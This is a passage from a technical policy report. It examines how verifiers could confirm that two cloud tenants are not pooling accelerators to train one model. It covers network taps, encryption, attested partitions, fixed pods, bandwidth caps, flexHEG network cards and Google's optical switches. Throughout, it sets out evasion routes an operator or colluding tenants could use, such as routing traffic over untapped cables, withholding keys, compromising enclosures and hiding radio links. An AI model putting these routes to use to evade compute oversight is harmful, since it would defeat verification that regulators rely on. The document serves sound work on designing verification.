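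Cankaya considers the cables between leaf and spine switches the lowest practical place for taps in most data centres. A verifier would therefore need to require separate leaf switches for A and B before the operator assigned their servers. This requirement would take some flexibility away from an operator that normally fills any empty slot.

The supply of optical switches is another limit. Cankaya uses an estimate of 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide. At one switch per 256 accelerators, covering them would require about 58,600 switches, and manufacturers made about 10,000 in 2023.

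### Prototypes

Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that two companies have built prototypes with physical taps, Ulyssean in 2025 and Amodo in 2026. Amodo, a research and development company in Sheffield, has also used smart network cards to build a limiter that caps the bandwidth of a single tray of accelerators. Sarbakysh and Moskvin take its success as support for bandwidth limits like those in their own experiment.

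Amodo's limiter would not separate A from B, because both have legitimate heavy traffic, but it suits operators that promise to serve only finished models. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a similar design for that purpose. It places a limiter at the boundary of each group of accelerators and uses a router to assign customers' requests to groups at random.

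Cankaya says it is an open question whether passive taps can work at the speed of current back-end networks, and that Amodo is investigating it. He also notes that nobody has yet built the header-cleaning part of the gateway as fixed hardware. The closest precedent is a reprogrammed network switch from Rice University. The simulation in *Fingerprinting* ran in Python at about 39 Mbit/s, roughly 2,500 times slower than a typical 100 Gbit/s cable at the edge of a data centre, though the paper cites hardware that cleans headers at full speed.

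In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya says technical demonstrations are in their infancy and short of people and money. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Amodo's head calls on the British government to fund such work and acknowledges the company's commercial interest.

### Encryption

A sampler can still read the addresses it needs when traffic is encrypted, because switches have to read them to forward packets. But encryption is a serious obstacle if the verifier wants to know what the packets contain.

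*Fingerprinting* proposes two ways to handle encrypted traffic. The operator can place the taps where it has already decrypted the traffic. Alternatively, the taps can hash the encrypted packets, and the operator can keep the keys and give them to the protected facility after the connection ends.

Both answers assume that the operator holds the keys, but A and B rent whole servers and can encrypt data before it reaches the network. The verifier would have to require the tenants to keep their own keys, and count any data the tenants could not decrypt as a failed challenge. Otherwise, A could store an update for B as an unreadable file and claim to have lost the key.

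Trusted execution environments make recorded traffic harder still to decrypt, because they can create keys inside a chip and never release them. Cankaya calls later decryption "fundamentally difficult" in that case. He adds that most advanced AI systems still use unencrypted internal networks, though NVIDIA is moving towards encrypting them.

### The privacy of other tenants

A tap on a shared cable records the traffic of every tenant that uses it, including tenants unconnected to A and B. The proposers reply that only hashes leave the building and that the protected facility reveals nothing but its verdict.

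Hashing alone may not keep a short message secret, because the verifier could guess the message and check whether its hash matches. The *Fingerprinting* paper considers a chip that computes 200 trillion hashes per second. If only about 1,000 tokens are plausible at each position, the chip could recover passages of up to about seven tokens in a month. The paper therefore suggests hashing at least ten tokens together, or hashing larger groups of packets.

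Larger groups create a different problem in a shared cloud. If one hash covers packets from A and from an unrelated tenant C, the operator must put C's data into the protected facility too when answering a challenge about A, which C's contract might forbid. Taps on leaf switches that only A uses would largely avoid the problem, since nearly all the traffic there belongs to A.

The facility would need exceptional protection because it would contain programmable machines that the verifier trusts, working on tenants' models and data. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter.

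### Taps compared with attested partitions

Taps are mainly useful when the verifier suspects the operator, because an honest operator can copy traffic inside its own switches and show the verifier the result. They also satisfy different conditions than attestation by cards and switches does. In the table, "attested partitions" assumes future hardware that signs its partition tables.

| Condition | Attested partitions | Taps |
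|---|---|---|
| Complete account of accelerators and links | Partly, if switches also report their neighbours | No, inspectors have to find every cable |
| Known firmware | Yes, if switches can attest as well as cards | Unnecessary for switches, but the taps must be trustworthy |
| Settings are as claimed | Yes | Unnecessary, since taps record the packets |
| Settings stayed that way | Only with a signed log of changes | Continuous where taps hash everything, otherwise by sampling |
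| No other path | No | Only for paths with taps |
| Separate parties | No | No |

Taps also let the facility check the training itself. It could take one of A's saved models, re-run the next training step on A's declared data and compare the result with what A's servers produced. If B had contributed an update, A's data would not account for the change in the model. This check would work even if an employee had carried the update in on a disk, which no partition or tap could detect directly.

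A training step on four million tokens takes A's 512 accelerators about eight seconds, so 32 accelerators could repeat it in a little over two minutes. But because of rounding, the result changes slightly with the order of calculations, and Cankaya considers exact reproduction of back-end traffic speculative. A could also declare text written by B as ordinary training data, and the re-run would match perfectly.

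Taps could also audit an attested fabric. Signed reports from the cards could supply the list of addresses that the taps lack, and the taps could then test whether the switches enforce the signed tables.

The test would be simple on InfiniBand, because a tap can read the partition key in each data packet. Apart from management traffic, the cables above A's leaf switches should carry only A's key, 0x8001, and only packets between A's own addresses. A single packet with the shared key 0x8003, or one addressed to B, would contradict the signed tables.

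For such an audit, the verifier should still put splitters on all 512 cables and keep secret which ones it checks. If it installed only 50, the operator could see where they were and route the tenants' traffic over the other 462 cables.

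## Fixed pods of accelerators

Attestation and taps can help a verifier catch an operator that joins two tenants. Other proposals would make joining them physically hard. They divide accelerators into groups called pods, with fast links inside each pod and slow links, or none, to the outside. If A and B each had a pod, the operator could not connect them by editing a table.

### Fixed sets and adjustable caps

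Gabriel Kulp and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024 as the "fixed set", a group of chips configured in advance to communicate quickly with each other and only slowly with anything else. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares this with a more flexible version.

In a fixed pod, each chip can connect only to the other chips in its pod. The chips check for unauthorised changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip, and stop working if they find any. The boundary is part of the hardware, so the operator has no setting to change.

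With an adjustable cap, a regulator or another trusted body sets how many chips may connect. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. The chips also check the cap periodically and cut connections if it has been lowered.

A cap would be a poor way to separate A from B. In ring all-reduce, each participant exchanges data with only two neighbours, so all 1,024 accelerators could form a ring while staying far below a cap on each chip's partners. The chips would have to count the whole connected group. Even then, the cap would not distinguish A's accelerators from B's. If the regulator raised A's cap to 2,000 because A was expanding, A could connect to B's 512 accelerators without exceeding it.

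Both versions need chips that can block connections. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all traffic that leaves a chip, so that whoever distributes the keys decides which chips can connect. The H100 can already encrypt traffic on PCIe, its link to the rest of the server, but would probably need extra hardware to encrypt NVLink traffic. Operators' existing management software could enforce limits without new chips, but a dishonest operator might easily tamper with it.

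It is also an open question how a verifier could check remotely that a pod is intact, so a fixed pod would still need attestation or inspectors.

### Slowing training a hundredfold

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart adapt the fixed set to existing chips by limiting bandwidth in the networking equipment at the edge of the pod. A physical switch sets the connection to either its normal speed, such as 400 Gbit/s, or about 1 Mbit/s. Inspectors and security cameras monitor the switch's position.

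Like the cap that Sarbakysh and Moskvin later proposed, the slow setting should allow inference but prevent large training runs. Scher and Thiergart choose pods of 128 H100s, which they consider large enough to serve big models efficiently. Meta also used groups of 128 for each copy of Llama 3.1 405B during most of its training. They derive the speed limit from that model:

1. Its gradient takes up about 812 gigabytes. Ordinary training exchanges this every 6.2 seconds, which requires 131 GB/s in each direction.
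2. Low-communication methods might send a hundredth of the data a hundredth as often, which requires 13.1 MB/s.
3. To make even this training take about a hundred times as long, the limit has to be about 0.13 MB/s, or roughly 1 Mbit/s.
4. Answering text requests needs at most about 0.085 MB/s per pod, so it fits within the limit.

A three-month training run would then take 25 years. Scher and Thiergart present this as a strong deterrent, not a guarantee, and say their allowance for low-communication methods is a large source of error. They also consider splitting a model's layers between pods. At 1 Mbit/s, only about 12.5 tokens per second could pass from one pod to the next, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression, while Llama's training processed about 2.6 million tokens per second.

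With pods of 128, A could not train its own model across its 512 accelerators, so each tenant would need a pod of 512. At 1 Mbit/s, a full 140-gigabyte update would take 13 days to leave A's pod. A compressed update would take about four hours, or 3,800 training steps, which is nearly four times the longest interval that Koneputugodage and colleagues tested.

Under the same limit, one 980-gigabyte checkpoint would take three months to leave the pod, so A would need its own storage inside the pod. Loading the Llama model would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing the fast connection perhaps once every 48 hours. If A's and B's pods both had the fast connection at the same time, the tenants could exchange a full update in about three seconds.

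Hidden radio links are another risk. A transmitter as fast as a 5G phone, at about 500 Mbit/s, would reach 500 times the limit, so the proposal includes a Faraday cage around each pod to block radio signals.

A treaty might still count such pods as one cluster. The draft text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if their servers are connected at more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they are networked to work together. Under that definition, A's and B's pods would form one cluster if they were in the same building, even with no cable between them.

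### A check in the network card

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would let governments change the rules without replacing the hardware. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes open-source devices that rival states could inspect and that would resist tampering, even by states. Each device combines a secure enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that checks what an accelerator is doing.

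Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recommend placing the processor where all data entering or leaving the accelerator has to pass through it. They call this an "interlock". One way to build it is to replace or reprogram the network card, much as AWS uses its Nitro cards as a security boundary. The cards would form a cluster as follows:

1. The operator declares which devices need to send data to each other.
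2. Each card asks an outside authority for permission to send to the devices on its list.
3. The authority approves the list and supplies those devices' public keys.
4. The card creates a session key, encrypts it separately for each approved device and sends it.
5. The receiving cards use the session key to decrypt the sender's traffic.

If the authority approved only A's cards for A and only B's for B, the operator could still change the switches, but the cards could not read traffic from the other tenant. The guarantee processor would accept new rules only if enough of the parties named in advance approved them, so two rival governments could each have a veto over connecting A to B.

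The authority is optional in this design, because cards can look up keys in a local table instead. A verifier who distrusted the operator would have to insist on outside approval. The interlock would also have to cover every path out of the servers. A's and B's servers have 1,024 back-end cards and 128 front-end cards, and a single ordinary card could let gradients out. NVLink traffic bypasses the network cards, so in newer racks the accelerators would need to encrypt it too. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting NVLink would take about 3% of an H100's computing power, compared with 0.5% for PCIe. Switches that add up gradients in transit would need guarantee processors too, since they have to decrypt the data first.

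Replacing network cards would be faster than redesigning accelerators, but large cloud companies would have to give up some of their own networking technology. If manufacturers built the processor into new accelerators, Petrie and Aarne expect these to displace older chips in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after work starts. Ansari also favours enclosed guarantee processors for international verification, but would use the performance counters in existing chips where providers cooperate with their own government.

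The enclosure could show signs of tampering or destroy the accelerator when someone opens it, for example with a voltage surge from a capacitor. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. This is a serious weakness for separating A from B, because a cheat would not have to open all 1,024 enclosures. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised devices could pass averaged gradients between clusters.

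### Moving mirrors in Google's data centres

Google already physically separates groups of its accelerators, which are called tensor processing units (TPUs). *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) describes a system of 4,096 TPUs in 64 racks. Copper cables connect the 64 chips in each rack into a cube, and 96 optical links run from each cube to 48 optical circuit switches. Inside each switch, tiny mirrors steer the light from one fibre into another. The switch does not read packets, so there are no labels or routing tables to check.

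Google uses switches to join racks into "slices" of the size each job needs. Jouppi and colleagues write that the switches provide "an air gapped network isolation between different slices", which improves security when customers share the system. *Lightwave Fabrics* (Liu, Urata and colleagues, 2023) also calls slices "physically isolated".

"Air gapped" accurately describes only the network between TPUs. The servers also use an ordinary data-centre network, which Google manages separately. It gives each TPU 50 to 100 times less bandwidth than the network between TPUs, but Liu and colleagues explain that Google can use it to train models too large for one 4,096-chip system. Two tenants could train together the same way if Google let their servers communicate. The mirrors also cannot separate tenants who share a rack, and 29% of slices were smaller than a rack in a sample from one day in November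 2022.

The mirrors are also under software control. *Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) describes a program called Pod Manager that sets them for each job, making many tens of thousands of connection changes per system per day. A mirror moves in milliseconds. Although the separation is physical, Google can change it as easily as Oracle can change a partition key.

Suppose A and B each rented 512 TPUs, or eight racks. Each of the 48 switches would make eight connections for A and eight for B, for a total of 768 connections. Google would have to redirect 128 of those connections to turn the two slices into one of 1,024 chips. Even one redirected connection would be useful to the tenants, because it would carry 50 gigabytes per second and could transfer a 140-gigabyte gradient in 2.8 seconds.

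A switch could probably attest to its mirror positions. Each switch already has two cameras that photograph the mirrors to keep them aligned. If a protected component signed the positions along with a nonce, a verifier could work out which ports were connected. The verifier would need reports from 48 switches, but firmware that ignores a partition table would not be a concern, since light from one port can reach only one other port.

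Zu and colleagues do not describe any such report, and one would leave gaps. The cameras show which ports are connected but not which racks the fibres at those ports lead to. Google's software could fill this gap because it makes the TPUs identify their neighbours before each job. However, it runs inside the customer's job, so the TPUs themselves would have to sign the result to prevent colluding tenants from falsifying it. Google, like AWS, designs its own hardware, so a verifier who distrusted Google could not rely on evidence from another manufacturer. The verifier would also need a signed log of changes, as with partition tables.

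The verifier also could not freeze the boundary by disconnecting the control electronics, because the mirrors lose their positions without the boards that drive them. A permanent boundary would need fixed fibres.

### What a fixed boundary costs

Fixed pods would give a cloud the same problems that led Google to abandon the fixed wiring of its earlier systems. In those systems, the scheduler could run a 256-chip job only if it found 256 idle chips next to each other. With optical switches, it can use any four idle racks. Liu and colleagues calculate that if each server works 99.9% of the time, a fixed version of the 4,096-chip system could reliably use only 25% of its chips for 1,024-chip jobs. The switches raise this to 75%. They make the system about 6% more expensive than fixed wiring would, and Google reports utilisation above 98%.

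Suppose A rents 512 accelerators today and needs 2,000 next month. With partition keys, the operator could add any 1,488 free accelerators on the fabric. With pods of 512, it could give A three more pods, but A could not train one model across all four and would need a single larger pod. If the operator reserved a pod of 2,000 from the start, almost three quarters of it would be idle for the first month.

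| Boundary | How A gets 2,000 accelerators | Who can join A to B |
|---|---|---|
| Partition keys | The operator edits the tables | The operator, within seconds |
| Optical switches | The operator moves mirrors, adding whole racks | The operator, within milliseconds |
| Limiter at the edge of the pod | The operator recables under inspection | The operator, but cameras would show it |
| Fixed pod | A moves to a larger pod, if one is free | Only someone who defeats the hardware |
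| flexHEG network cards | The authority approves a longer list | The authority, or someone who defeats the hardware |

Repairs are another difficulty. According to Zu and colleagues, about 0.08% of TPU machines fail each day. A slice of 512 chips has 128 machines, so one would fail roughly every ten days. A fixed pod that rejected all new chips would shrink steadily. But a procedure for replacing broken chips could let the operator add one of B's servers to A's pod. O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement as an unsolved problem.

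Fixed pods would therefore suit data centres that a treaty dedicates to one purpose better than clouds whose tenants change every month. FlexHEG cards are more practical for a commercial cloud if the authority can approve new lists quickly.

### Training that pods would still allow

Developers can train smaller models inside a pod. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s could perform about 1.6 × 10^24 operations in a year, roughly a sixth of the European threshold. Scher and Thiergart warn that better algorithms may reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous model, so a pod size that is safe today may later be too large.

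A and B could also train specialist models separately and combine them once, as in *KALAVAI*. Sending one model out of a pod would take 13 days, a short delay in a 300-day rental.

The limit also would not stop B from writing training text for A's model, because generating synthetic data is inference, as Scher and Thiergart note. At 17 bits per token, B could send A a trillion tokens over a 1 Mbit/s connection in 197 days.
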